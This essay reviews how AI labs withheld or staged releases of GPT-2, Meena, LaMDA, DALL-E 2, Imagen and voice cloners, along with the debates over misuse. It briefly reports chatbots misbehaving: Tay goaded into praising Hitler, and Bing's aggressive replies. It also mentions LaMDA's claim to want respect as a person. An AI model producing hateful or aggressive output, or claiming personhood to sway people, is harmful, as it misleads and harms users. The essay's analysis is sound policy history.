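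Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, thought OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. His article there, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguishes destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as edited photographs. He argues that governments have to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, whereas knowing about a deception does help. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, while Photoshop did society little harm because everybody knew about it. Zhang therefore thought the best defence against machine-written text was to make the technology as familiar as possible. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

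In an essay replying to Zhang's, Zelikman argued that people use pictures mainly to support what someone has said or written, whereas they tell each other most things in writing, so distrusting all writing would do far more harm than distrusting all pictures. He considered three ways people might adapt. Websites could verify every user, which would end anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trusted, which would reinforce echo chambers. Or they could write at greater length than a machine could manage, but few people want to do that in a comment section, and better models would soon be able to write as much. He mainly feared astroturfing, the faking of public support, and mentioned the false comments that had flooded a US regulator while it was deciding on net neutrality.

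Eight months later, Weiss's false comments on a government website showed that Zelikman was right about the danger, but Weiss needed only the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had not held back. The comments also weaken Zhang's argument, because awareness of a deception helps only if people can act on it, and the people who failed to spot the comments knew they were looking for fakes.

Zelikman expected somebody to replicate the model within a few months, and he conceded that large companies and governments could do so at any time. He valued the discussion that withholding it prompted. One of his headings is "Legislation Needs Hype", and he called GPT-2 a good "toy example" on which to practise for more serious cases. His was a leading public defence of the decision, and it relied partly on the attention that critics were accusing OpenAI of seeking.

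Besides complaining about the unsupported warnings, the EFF objected that OpenAI had decided alone to withhold the model, though the EFF did not insist that withholding was wrong. The group wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model and to consult people outside the company before making such decisions. It also warned that private laboratories, which already had reasons to keep data and code to themselves, would take OpenAI's example as permission to publish less.

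### What other laboratories did

A staged release only works if others who can build the same model also hold back. Howard's figures suggested that many could, and the real barrier was even lower because Google's cloud service gave free computing to people trying to reproduce GPT-2. Several groups had comparable models within seven months.

| 2019 | Who | What they published | What they held back |
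|---|---|---|---|
| May | University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Grover) | Training code, smaller models, detectors of every size | The largest model, until September |
| June | Connor Leahy, a student in Germany | An account of how he replicated GPT-2 | The model |
| July | AI21 Labs, a start-up (HAIM) | A model with 345 million parameters | Anything larger |
| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, Brown University | A replica of the full GPT-2 | Nothing |
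| September | Salesforce, a software company (CTRL) | A model with 1.6 billion parameters | Nothing |

AI21 Labs copied OpenAI's approach most closely. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* quotes the start-up's explanation that its model was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". Hugging Face, which distributes software for language models, also adopted parts of OpenAI's approach.

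The Grover team followed OpenAI in holding back its largest model, although it disagreed with OpenAI. The researchers built Grover to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it, and people rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda by human writers. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that the greatest danger lay in not releasing such models, because defenders could not study them. He thought Grover's detectors were enough protection, but he had heard other researchers' worries and held back the largest version because publishing it immediately might "rub people the wrong way". Researchers could get it by emailing Zellers, who would first look up their names on Google.

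This shows that OpenAI had made publishing a large model slightly embarrassing, though it had not convinced Zellers that the models were dangerous. Matching OpenAI by model size made limited sense as a precaution, because Grover was better at fake news than a GPT-2 model of the same size. Its users could specify a headline and web address for the article they wanted, and they needed fewer attempts to get a believable one.

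Leahy announced in June that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had never used the relevant tools before and spent about 200 hours on the project, with free computing from Google and code from OpenAI that he described as "basically 80% of what you need". He told Shevlane that OpenAI's secrecy, though meant to delay replication, was part of the attraction, because it had turned GPT-2 into a myth and made copying it seem cool.

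Clark spoke to him the next day and explained the possible misuses in more detail, citing Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the point but still leaned towards publishing. Then he talked to a researcher, whom Shevlane calls Buck, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of future, much more powerful AI. Buck said that releasing GPT-2 would do little harm in itself. It was more important that laboratories could take their time over a worrying model without being mocked, Buck argued, and Leahy risked becoming famous as the first person to break that norm. Leahy changed his mind completely and did not publish his model.

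In an *Addendum* to his announcement, Leahy judged his replica no more dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2, because he had trained it differently. He still held it back, since someone might use it as a shortcut to a better replica.

Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students, trained their replica of GPT-2 with Google's research credits. They wanted to show that any competent bad actor could do the same, which would make OpenAI's partial release pointless. On standard tests their model was generally a little worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the 774M version that OpenAI had just released. They had emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice but got no reply, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy staff. Cohen argued to MIT Technology Review that withholding such models slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

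Salesforce went furthest when it released CTRL. Critics had often said that GPT-2 was a poor tool for propagandists because they could not control what it wrote about. CTRL removed much of that difficulty by letting users request, for example, text in the style of a conspiracy-theory forum. Salesforce discussed the release with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, but not with OpenAI. It attached a list of harms for users to avoid, which it acknowledged had no legal force.

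Shevlane estimates that holding back the full GPT-2 delayed malicious people from downloading something like it by about four to seven months, and calls this a partial success. That seems right if the aim was delay. A few groups waited voluntarily, which had not happened before in the field. But the arrangement depended on restraint from everyone who could afford the computing, including at least three students.

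### An argument borrowed from software security

In its announcement, OpenAI called its decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where it means telling a program's maker about a flaw privately and waiting for a fix before telling the public. Howard used the same comparison when he wrote that he did not want to encourage "zero-day" releases, meaning attacks or disclosures that give defenders no time to prepare.

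Critics of the hold also drew on computer security, where researchers have long argued that attackers will find flaws anyway, that defenders need to know about them, and that secrecy protects poorly. Zellers and Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, defended publishing with similar arguments. Socher had first criticised OpenAI because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his team published CTRL, he said that the models did carry dangers and that this was a reason for more openness. Gokaslan objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI was taking many months.

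Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argued that neither side should have relied on the comparison. They proposed that publishing research can increase or reduce misuse, depending on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The effect also depends on whether defenders would have found the knowledge themselves, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to put that defence in place everywhere.

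Software flaws mostly meet the conditions that favour publishing. Many people can find the same flaw, a programmer can often fix it within weeks, the fix removes the problem entirely, and an automatic update delivers it to millions of machines. Physical locks don't meet these conditions. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

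Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI often exploits weaknesses that, like those in locks, are hard to fix. In one fraud they cite, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can fix and few would want to. Telling the public to distrust what it hears or reads makes people doubt true things as well. Detection doesn't fully solve the problem either. Grover's developers found that when they discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many of the new examples. In many cases the defenders would be companies like Facebook, with large AI teams that could have made the discovery themselves. Publication would help them less than it would help a moderately skilled attacker who could use a finished model but not build one.

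The EFF had also rejected the comparison with software vulnerabilities, because there was no software maker to warn and society itself was at risk. Since no patch was on the way, Shevlane and Dafoe thought publishing gained little for defenders, while the EFF thought waiting gained nothing and the public needed to learn about the technology as soon as possible. They disagreed about whether ordinary people and independent researchers can do anything useful once they have the model.

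The GPT-2 case gives each side some support. Publishing the models helped researchers build better detectors, as the EFF's position would predict, but the detectors were not good enough to settle the matter. Attackers also gained little, as far as anyone could observe, so publication probably made little difference to either attack or defence. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively suggested that publishing AI research in general would increase harm in a significant fraction of cases, which could be true even if GPT-2 was not one of them.

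Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the argument that publishing does no harm if somebody else is about to publish the same thing, because if every laboratory reasons that way, they all publish. In their view, a researcher should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Buck had asked Leahy a similar question, and the Brown students had acted on the argument that Shevlane and Dafoe rejected.

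### What researchers in general thought

The people who complained on Twitter in February may not have been typical. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. The survey ran in September and October 2019, after the Brown replica and before OpenAI released the full model. Of the 524 respondents, 59 percent agreed that institutions should review work for possible harm before publishing it, though only 20 percent agreed strongly.

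In the same survey, 84 percent of respondents said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 percent said this of the trained model. OpenAI had published its methods and withheld the trained model, so its choice was closer to respondents' views than the reaction suggested. Respondents also placed OpenAI among the more trusted technology companies, along with DeepMind, Google and Microsoft.

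Zhang and colleagues did not ask whether OpenAI had been right about GPT-2. A respondent could favour reviewing dangerous research and still think this model was harmless or the announcement was a stunt. Only 17 percent of the researchers they contacted replied, and people who care about the ethics of publishing may have been keener to answer, although Zhang and colleagues found no worrying sign of bias. But the results make it hard to argue that the field as a whole rejected the idea of withholding a model.

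### What OpenAI's staff later said about their motives

The most detailed later evidence on why OpenAI acted comes from Shevlane's interviews with its staff, who are given pseudonyms. A senior staff member he calls Cameron said colleagues who tried GPT-2 during 2018 grew more uneasy as it improved. People told Cameron not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Brexit on a laptop in an airport and posted it for colleagues, noting how many attempts each sample had taken.

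That supports reading the decision as caution, but Cameron also gave another reason. Withholding GPT-2 was "also a symbolic thing", a chance to do something different from the default. In Cameron's view, if laboratories did not start changing their habits while it still looked like a joke, they would not be ready when it mattered. A second member of the policy team agreed that there was "some symbolism" in the decision.

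Competition also played a part. In January 2019, Google researchers published a post on a related system, Transformer-XL, and listed generating realistic long articles among its exciting uses. Cameron and others at OpenAI read it and expected Google to release such a model in the usual way, without discussing the risks. Cameron recalled that they concluded, "We should try and frame this." OpenAI announced GPT-2 about two weeks later.

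These recollections come from people with a stake in how the story looks, and at least some date from 2020 or later. But they admit to symbolism and to hurrying ahead of Google, which is not especially flattering and so makes them more believable. They also fit the way OpenAI handled the press. A laboratory that mainly feared misuse could have said nothing, but setting an example before a rival spoke required an audience. Critics were therefore right that OpenAI wanted attention, but probably wrong that it wanted it mainly for the model, since Cameron describes OpenAI positioning itself in a debate to change how laboratories publish.

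It also means that OpenAI's public explanation was incomplete. The announcement mentioned publication norms but put the danger first, and the danger was what reporters wrote about and researchers tested. If OpenAI had led with the argument that changed Leahy's mind, that holding back GPT-2 was practice on a fairly harmless model, the headlines might have been duller and it might have been harder to accuse OpenAI of exaggerating.

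### How people use the episode today

Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. In a passage quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he wrote that forecasts of AI risk tend to come true eventually, but that "we have a poor record" of judging when, at what scale and how severely. He thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. He still supported the original recommendation that governments monitor AI's effects more systematically. Willison added that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20, compared with the $50,000 or more that Howard had estimated five years earlier.

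Teachers use the case too. Santa Clara University's *Open Source AI* asks students to identify who stood to gain or lose from the full release, and to judge OpenAI's decision to go ahead with it in November 2019.

Most often, though, people bring it up as a warning that proved false. When an old news story about GPT-2 resurfaced on the discussion site Hacker News (2026) in April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, one commenter objected that the cases differed because OpenAI had only considered it too dangerous to publish the full weights. The commenter was right about OpenAI's wording, but the distinction made little difference in 2019, because only a few partners and reporters could use the full GPT-2 without the weights.

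## Google's Meena and LaMDA: chatbots kept inside the company, 2020 to 2023

In January 2020, less than three months after OpenAI published the full GPT-2, Google announced a chatbot called Meena but did not let the public use it. Over the next three years Google built a much larger successor, LaMDA, and kept that inside the company too, apart from a small trial. It said little about either decision. The decisions drew public attention only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when journalists and Google staff asked how the company had let a rival get ahead.

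### Meena

Meena was a single neural network that could chat about anything, while most chatbots of the time did one narrow job or relied on handwritten rules. Google's researchers trained it to predict the next word in 40 billion words of public social media conversations. It had 2.6 billion parameters, 1.7 times as many as GPT-2.

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested Meena by having people chat with several bots and judge whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" usually makes sense but would fit almost any conversation. A bot's score was the average of the two percentages. People talking to each other scored 86 percent, Meena 79, and two well-known older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, 56 each. Google had devised the measure itself, but Meena's lead over the older chatbots was large.

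In one chat the researchers picked out, Meena told a person that a cow had studied "bovine sciences" at Harvard and that horses go to "Hayvard". The researchers could not find the joke in its training data. But an earlier version of Meena repeated itself in about a third of conversations. When one tester accused it of lying, it kept answering that it would love to go to Japan.

In Google's blog post *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (2020), Adiwardana and Luong wrote that because of challenges with safety and bias, "we are not currently releasing an external research demo". They were weighing the risks and benefits of sharing the trained model and thought they might share it in the coming months. They named no particular harm and no condition for release. OpenAI had published a small GPT-2 on the day it withheld the large one, whereas Google released only a paper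 and some sample conversations. Hardly anyone objected. VentureBeat gave the decision one sentence, and TNW (2020) mentioned it at the end of its article as a pity for open-source developers.

### LaMDA

At Google's annual conference in May 2021, chief executive Sundar Pichai played two recorded conversations with LaMDA, in which the model answered questions as if it were Pluto in one and a paper airplane in the other. In the "Responsibility first" section of the accompanying post, *LaMDA*, Google warned that language models can absorb bias, imitate hateful speech and repeat misleading information, and said that minimising such risks was its highest priority. It also said it would add conversational abilities to more of its products, but gave no date.

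*LaMDA*, published in January 2022 by Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, gave the fullest account of the model's shortcomings. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena. The model wrote several possible replies, discarded those it rated as unsafe and picked the highest-rated of the rest. To train it to rate replies, Google paid workers to hold about 8,000 conversations with it, some of them meant to provoke harmful replies, and had other workers label the results.

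In a second stage, the model drafted a reply, looked up its claims with a search tool and rewrote the draft. When asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, for example, it first wrote that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although her first solo exhibitions came after his active years. After two searches, it dropped the claim and mentioned her training in Japanese flower arrangement instead.

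Making the model bigger improved its conversation but did little for safety. The workers' labels helped much more, yet LaMDA remained far behind the paid workers on both safety and factual support. In a test on factual conversation, known sources backed 73.2 percent of the replies that made claims about the world. When LaMDA played Mount Everest to teach people about the mountain, about 30 percent of its replies contained facts that the raters could not trace. Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that this was not the final version of LaMDA but a recipe for eventually making products.

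These figures are the best evidence that Google had safety and accuracy reasons for waiting. Google published them ten months before ChatGPT came out, so it cannot have invented them to excuse a late launch. But Thoppilan and colleagues listed LaMDA's faults without saying how good the model would have to be before Google released it.

### The dispute inside Google

Two of the paper's authors, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had left Google before it appeared. De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, had started the chatbot as a side project. Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design nearly all such models use, joined him later. In March 2023, the Wall Street Journal reconstructed their argument with management in an article also available from Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

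According to the article, the pair told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would revolutionise the way people searched the internet. They asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, tried to get it into Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users, and later asked for a public demonstration. Executives refused several times. The pair resigned in 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose chatbots play characters such as Socrates or a psychologist.

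Some of this comes from people who gave their names, and some does not.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Google's leaders rejected a limited release of Meena because it fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness | Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the chatbot until 2020 |
| The chatbot went through many reviews, and Google barred wider releases "for various reasons" | A Google spokesman |
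| De Freitas and Shazeer asked for researcher access, a place in Assistant and a public demonstration | Unnamed people |
| Pichai personally asked the pair to stay but would not promise a release | Unnamed people |
| Executives feared for Google's reputation and its search advertising | Unnamed current and former employees, and others |
| Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 | Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later dismissed |

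The refusals are well established, since Google's spokesman confirmed that the company had barred wider releases. Nemade also supports the official reason for at least one refusal. The evidence for what executives privately feared is weaker, because readers cannot tell who described those fears or whether they were present when executives discussed them.

Executives had good reasons to be nervous. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into praising Hitler, a case some Google employees cited. In 2018 a staff revolt over military work led Google to drop a Pentagon contract, and around then Pichai announced the AI principles that Nemade mentioned. In late 2020 the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru said Google had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous.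 Releasing such a program soon afterwards would have revived that dispute.

### A claim of sentience and a guarded trial

In June 2022 Google put Lemoine on leave after he argued that LaMDA was sentient. His evidence was a set of conversations with LaMDA, including a March 2022 interview in which it said it wanted people to respect it as a person. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality by hiring a lawyer to defend LaMDA's rights and talking to a member of Congress. Google said it had found no evidence of sentience and plenty of evidence against it. It dismissed him in July, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*.

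Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, reported that specialists thought Lemoine's claim about LaMDA was ridiculous. LaMDA would speak as Mount Everest or a paper airplane when asked, so its statements about itself were poor evidence of what it was. Five months earlier, Thoppilan and colleagues had warned that people might ascribe a personality to such systems. Lemoine did so even though he was a Google engineer, which was a further reason for caution.

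Lemoine told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, but decided against it when his conclusions began causing controversy inside the company. At the conference, Google announced AI Test Kitchen, an app offering the public a restricted form of LaMDA. SiliconANGLE's *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app* (2022) reported that the app began admitting small groups of people in the United States that August. People had to ask for access and could use the chatbot only in a few set scenarios. They could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, according to 9to5Google, and Google had asked product experts to attack the model to find flaws.

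The trial was a sensible compromise between secrecy and general release, and it weakens the case for the earlier refusals. If unnamed sources are right that Google refused to give even outside researchers access, it rejected something less risky than what it later offered to members of the public through an app. The trial did little to show the public that Google was being careful, because the press connected it with Lemoine. The Washington Examiner, for example, ran the headline *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient* (2022).

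### From "reputational risk" to Bard

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's launch, an employee at a company-wide meeting asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. CNBC obtained an account of the answers, and other outlets repeated it. Entrepreneur quotes Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, as saying that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk". In Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*, Dean also mentions bias, toxicity and models that "make stuff up". He and Pichai feared that a bad chatbot would damage people's trust in Google's other products, including search.

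Google's executives sounded a little different in public. That month James Manyika, a senior vice president, spoke of the technology's "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Curry, 2022, *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*). Manyika was describing dangers to society, while Dean's answer to his colleagues was largely about danger to Google. The two are connected, since people would blame Google for harm its chatbot did, but only concern for society sounds like restraint.

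Google soon dropped its caution. It declared a "code red" and called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. On 6 February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, it announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA technology. The next day, Microsoft was due to show a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google said it would test Bard first and release it widely in the coming weeks.

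Both companies' demonstrations contained factual errors. Google also showed AI answers in its search engine without links to their sources, which annoyed website owners who depend on Google for visitors. Mollman (2023) reports that staff found the Bard demonstration "demoralizing" and questioned Pichai about the company's plans at another meeting in early March.

### Safety, reputation or search advertising

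The safety explanation fits the earlier decisions better than the later one. Google's researchers had written about bias and false answers from the start, and LaMDA's test results show that these problems were real. Their concerns gained further support in February 2023, when Microsoft had to limit Bing's chatbot after users reported aggressive and disturbing replies. Google told the Journal that it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years.

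Google did not say that it had fixed the faults before announcing Bard. It said that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that because there was so much excitement, it wanted to give Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. Murray (2023) reports that when an interviewer asked Pichai in April about Bard's invented answers, he said they were "expected" and that nobody in the field had solved the problem. Google had added a button for checking Bard's answers with an ordinary search, a useful but simple safeguard that it could presumably have added to an earlier chatbot.

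A rival's launch can be a good reason for a cautious developer to stop waiting, as it was with GPT-2, but it was a weaker reason to release Bard. Google had worried that people would believe false answers because they came from Google, and ChatGPT did not reduce that risk.

ChatGPT made such answers less dangerous to Google's reputation. TheWrap's December 2022 article *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* predicted that ChatGPT would draw criticism that Google would otherwise have faced, and would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots. Meanwhile, waiting had started to make Google look slow. Concern for its reputation therefore explains both why Google held its chatbots back for so long and why it abruptly stopped doing so, and it is the explanation Google's executives gave their own staff. Nemade, who later cited the AI principles to the Journal, told TheWrap that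 Google "thinks a lot about how something can damage its reputation".

Search advertising could explain the same sequence. Most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Google's parent company earned in 2022 came from search ads, and people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on anything. TheWrap argued that this gave Google little incentive to change search until it knew how to sell ads in a chat. It quoted Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who called this a real case of the "innovator's dilemma", in which a successful company neglects a new technology because it threatens the old business. Once Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing, Google risked losing searches even if it left its own search engine unchanged.

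But Levie was commenting from outside, and the Journal's sources on this point are unnamed. Meena in 2020 was good at jokes and small talk, and a supervised trial of it probably would not have cost Google much advertising revenue. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, said on the record that Google had been demonstrating AI-written search answers internally since early 2022. A company determined to protect the old format would have been less likely to do that. Worry about revenue probably made executives more reluctant, but there is little evidence that it decided any particular refusal.

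### Shazeer's account and Pichai's

Shazeer gave his own explanation in September 2023 to Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in his company. He recalled that the chatbot was a "viral sensation" inside Google, and that he and De Freitas eventually realised there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun" (Shazeer and Wang, *Universally Accessible Intelligence*, 2023).

Pichai discussed LaMDA in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He said LaMDA was in effect an early ChatGPT, but the version he saw was "a lot more toxic" and Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". Google did not yet have a version fully trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, he said, a method in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer.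 He added that Google's long concern with search quality may have led it to set a higher bar, and that it had deliberately constrained LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen.

Pichai's and Shazeer's accounts agree on most of the facts. Toxic replies would create a brand risk, and a higher bar for quality could be what Shazeer found so frustrating. The accounts differ on whether Google would have released a chatbot once it had improved the model. Pichai says the company was working out how to do so, and AI Test Kitchen is some evidence of that. Shazeer thought a large company would never take the risk, and the refusals he had met since Meena support his view. The question can't be settled because ChatGPT came out first.

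Both men also had something to defend. Shazeer was promoting a start-up that depended on Google having been too timid, and Pichai was explaining why his company had lost the lead. Shazeer's start-up could be bolder partly because of what it sold. He pointed out that a chatbot doctor has to be very careful about false information, but an artificial friend is entertainment, where making things up is "a feature". A model can be ready to serve as an artificial friend and still be unfit to answer questions under Google's name.

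The press made Google's delay sound more planned than Pichai did. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reported that he had presented it as strategy, not failure. In the interview he also partly admitted to misjudging the market, saying that the value of such a product had not been entirely obvious and that in coding, where OpenAI could see its models improving quickly, "maybe there was a signal we were missing".

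### Why few people saw restraint

Critics had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity over GPT-2, but nobody accused Google of this over Meena, because Google had barely mentioned that it was holding the model back. For the same reason, it got little credit for caution. It had not told the public what danger it was avoiding, promised to wait for a particular safeguard, or set a date for reconsidering. When people later asked why they couldn't use LaMDA, Google could point only to general principles and some sentences in research posts.

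By holding back its chatbots, Google may have lost a great deal, including a lead in the field and two of its best researchers. But a sacrifice works as a signal only if outsiders know about it at the time. They learned the details from frustrated former employees and leaked meetings after ChatGPT had shown how popular such a product could be, and by then Google's losses looked like the result of a mistake. In 2024 Google brought De Freitas and Shazeer back in a deal that, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, paid their company's investors about two and a half times the share price of its last funding round. The deal made the original refusals look like an even worse business decision, though it isn't evidence about whether LaMDA was safe to release in 2021.

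Dean's explanation to staff didn't help either, because people admire a company for giving up profit to protect others, and he had said that Google was protecting its reputation, as businesses normally do. Google then introduced Bard within weeks, with errors in its first demonstration and no claim that the old problems were solved. Anyone who had accepted the safety explanation now had to explain why faults that had kept a chatbot inside Google for three years were tolerable once Microsoft was about to launch one. Most likely, Google's safety concerns were genuine but had never been strong enough to hold a product back once delay threatened the business.

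## Image and voice generators: DALL-E 2, Imagen, Voicebox and Voice Engine

In 2022, while Google was still keeping LaMDA to itself, Google and OpenAI both built programs that turn a written description into a picture. OpenAI gradually gave people access through a waiting list, while Google let nobody use its program. Over the next two years, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also had to decide whether to release programs that copy a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. By then people were already faking voices with other companies' tools, so few doubted the danger, but it was less clear that holding back one more tool would reduce it.

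### DALL-E 2's waiting list

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and let about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users try it. The model ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could watch for misuse and block requests. By 18 May early users had made more than 3 million images, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), and the company began admitting up to 1,000 people a week. The Decoder reported that about 450 images broke OpenAI's content rules.

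That is a tiny share, but it came from a small group that OpenAI had largely picked. By late September users were making 2 million images a day. At the same rate, about 300 of those images would have broken the rules each day, though better filters would lower that figure and less careful users would raise it.

OpenAI changed the system during the preview. Its *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) says that the company refused uploads of realistic faces, blocked attempts to depict celebrities and politicians, and removed the most explicit pictures from the training data. After early users flagged biased images, OpenAI altered how the system handled prompts such as "CEO". By its own count, users were then 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI learned more from staged access to DALL·E 2 than it had with GPT-2, when it had to search forums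 for signs of misuse.

| 2022 | Access to DALL-E 2 | Other image generators |
|---|---|---|
| April | About 200 trusted users | |
| May | Up to 1,000 new users a week | Google announces Imagen and withholds it |
| June | | A miniature imitation of DALL-E, open to anyone, goes viral |
| July | One million people invited, with paid credits | Midjourney opens to the public |
| August | | Stability AI publishes Stable Diffusion's weights |
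| September | Waiting list ends | |
| November | Developers can build it into their own apps | |

Stable Diffusion affected OpenAI's position more than the others did. Its weights had leaked 12 days into a planned staged release. People who downloaded the model could run it unmonitored and, as Solaiman notes of downloadable systems generally, disable its safety controls more easily. If OpenAI refused to generate an image of a politician, the person asking could now use Stable Diffusion instead. Stability AI made a selling point of its model's openness. VentureBeat reported that on the day OpenAI dropped its waiting list, a Stability AI executive wrote that the start-up was "putting the open back in AI".

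OpenAI's decision in July to invite a million people to DALL-E 2 was probably not a response to Midjourney, which had opened about a week earlier. The Decoder had already reported, when OpenAI was admitting 1,000 people a week, that a larger rollout was due that summer. Better filters don't fully explain the expansion. It looks like a product launch, because OpenAI went from admitting a few thousand people to inviting a million and began charging them. The end of the waiting list does look like a response to a rival, since it came about a month after Stable Diffusion's release.

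Competition is a better explanation for the end of the waiting list in September. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits stronger filters and new ways of detecting misuse, and doesn't mention rivals. Those improvements may well have been real, but by then the list did little to prevent misuse and was sending potential customers to Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. OpenAI would probably have dropped it soon anyway, and competition gave it a reason to do so faster.

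Some users thought OpenAI had waited too long. A commenter quoted in the blog post *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) said DALL-E had no equal at launch but had since "missed the boat". Critics of GPT-2 had accused OpenAI of exaggerating what it had built, whereas this commenter thought the company had wasted a real lead.

### Google keeps Imagen and Parti

Google announced Imagen in May 2022 and reported that people preferred its pictures to DALL-E 2's in side-by-side comparisons. It published examples but no code and no public demo where people could enter their own prompts. Google Research's main reasons were that people could misuse such a model in many ways and that its training data included pictures and captions collected from the web, which carry stereotypes. Google said it would look for a way to let outsiders audit the model without giving everyone unrestricted access.

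Google also kept back Parti, a second image generator. Imagen starts from a pattern of random dots and gradually refines it into a picture. Parti treats a picture as a sequence of codes and translates the written prompt into that sequence, according to Google's *How AI creates photorealistic images from text*. Google did not want to release Imagen or similar technology "without further safeguards in place", The Decoder reported. Google did not name the safeguards, so outsiders could not tell when it had met that condition.

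Outsiders couldn't judge the models well from the published pictures. Solaiman warns that developers of closed systems can choose flattering examples, such as pictures showing only animals or human silhouettes, which give little idea of how a model depicts people. Google had admitted that Imagen was biased, but nobody outside the company could measure how badly.

Google first let the general public make pictures with a version of Imagen in February 2024, through its chatbot Bard. That was about a year and a half after the release of Stable Diffusion, a free and comparable alternative. Google does not appear to have released Parti at all. The delay with Imagen is some evidence of caution, although Google was also slow with its chatbots, for reasons that had as much to do with its reputation as with public safety.

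### Three voice generators

The voice systems differed in how much speech they needed and in how firmly their developers held on to them.

| | Voicebox (Meta) | VALL-E 2 (Microsoft) | Voice Engine (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | June 2023 | 2024 | March 2024 |
| Recording needed | 2 seconds | 3 seconds; 10 gives better results | 15 seconds |
| Who could use it at first | Nobody outside Meta | Nobody outside Microsoft | About 10 developers |
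| By late 2026 | No sign of a release | No release planned, as of July | Voice cloning for approved customers only |

Meta trained Voicebox to fill a gap in a recording, given the words spoken and the sound on either side. This also let it remove a noise, replace a word the speaker got wrong, or continue in the same voice with new words, and it worked in six languages. Meta withheld the model and code "because of the potential risks of misuse", but The Independent pointed out that Meta had named no specific harm. Meta had also built software to tell Voicebox's output from real speech, and it described its method publicly.

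Meta's decision to hold back Voicebox stood out because the company usually favoured openness. It had given researchers its LLaMA language models that February, and in May it had published speech technology covering more than 1,000 languages. The Stack remarked on the contrast with Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI. Meta had less reason than Google to hold a model back out of habit, so its decision is better evidence of caution than the same decision by Google would have been.

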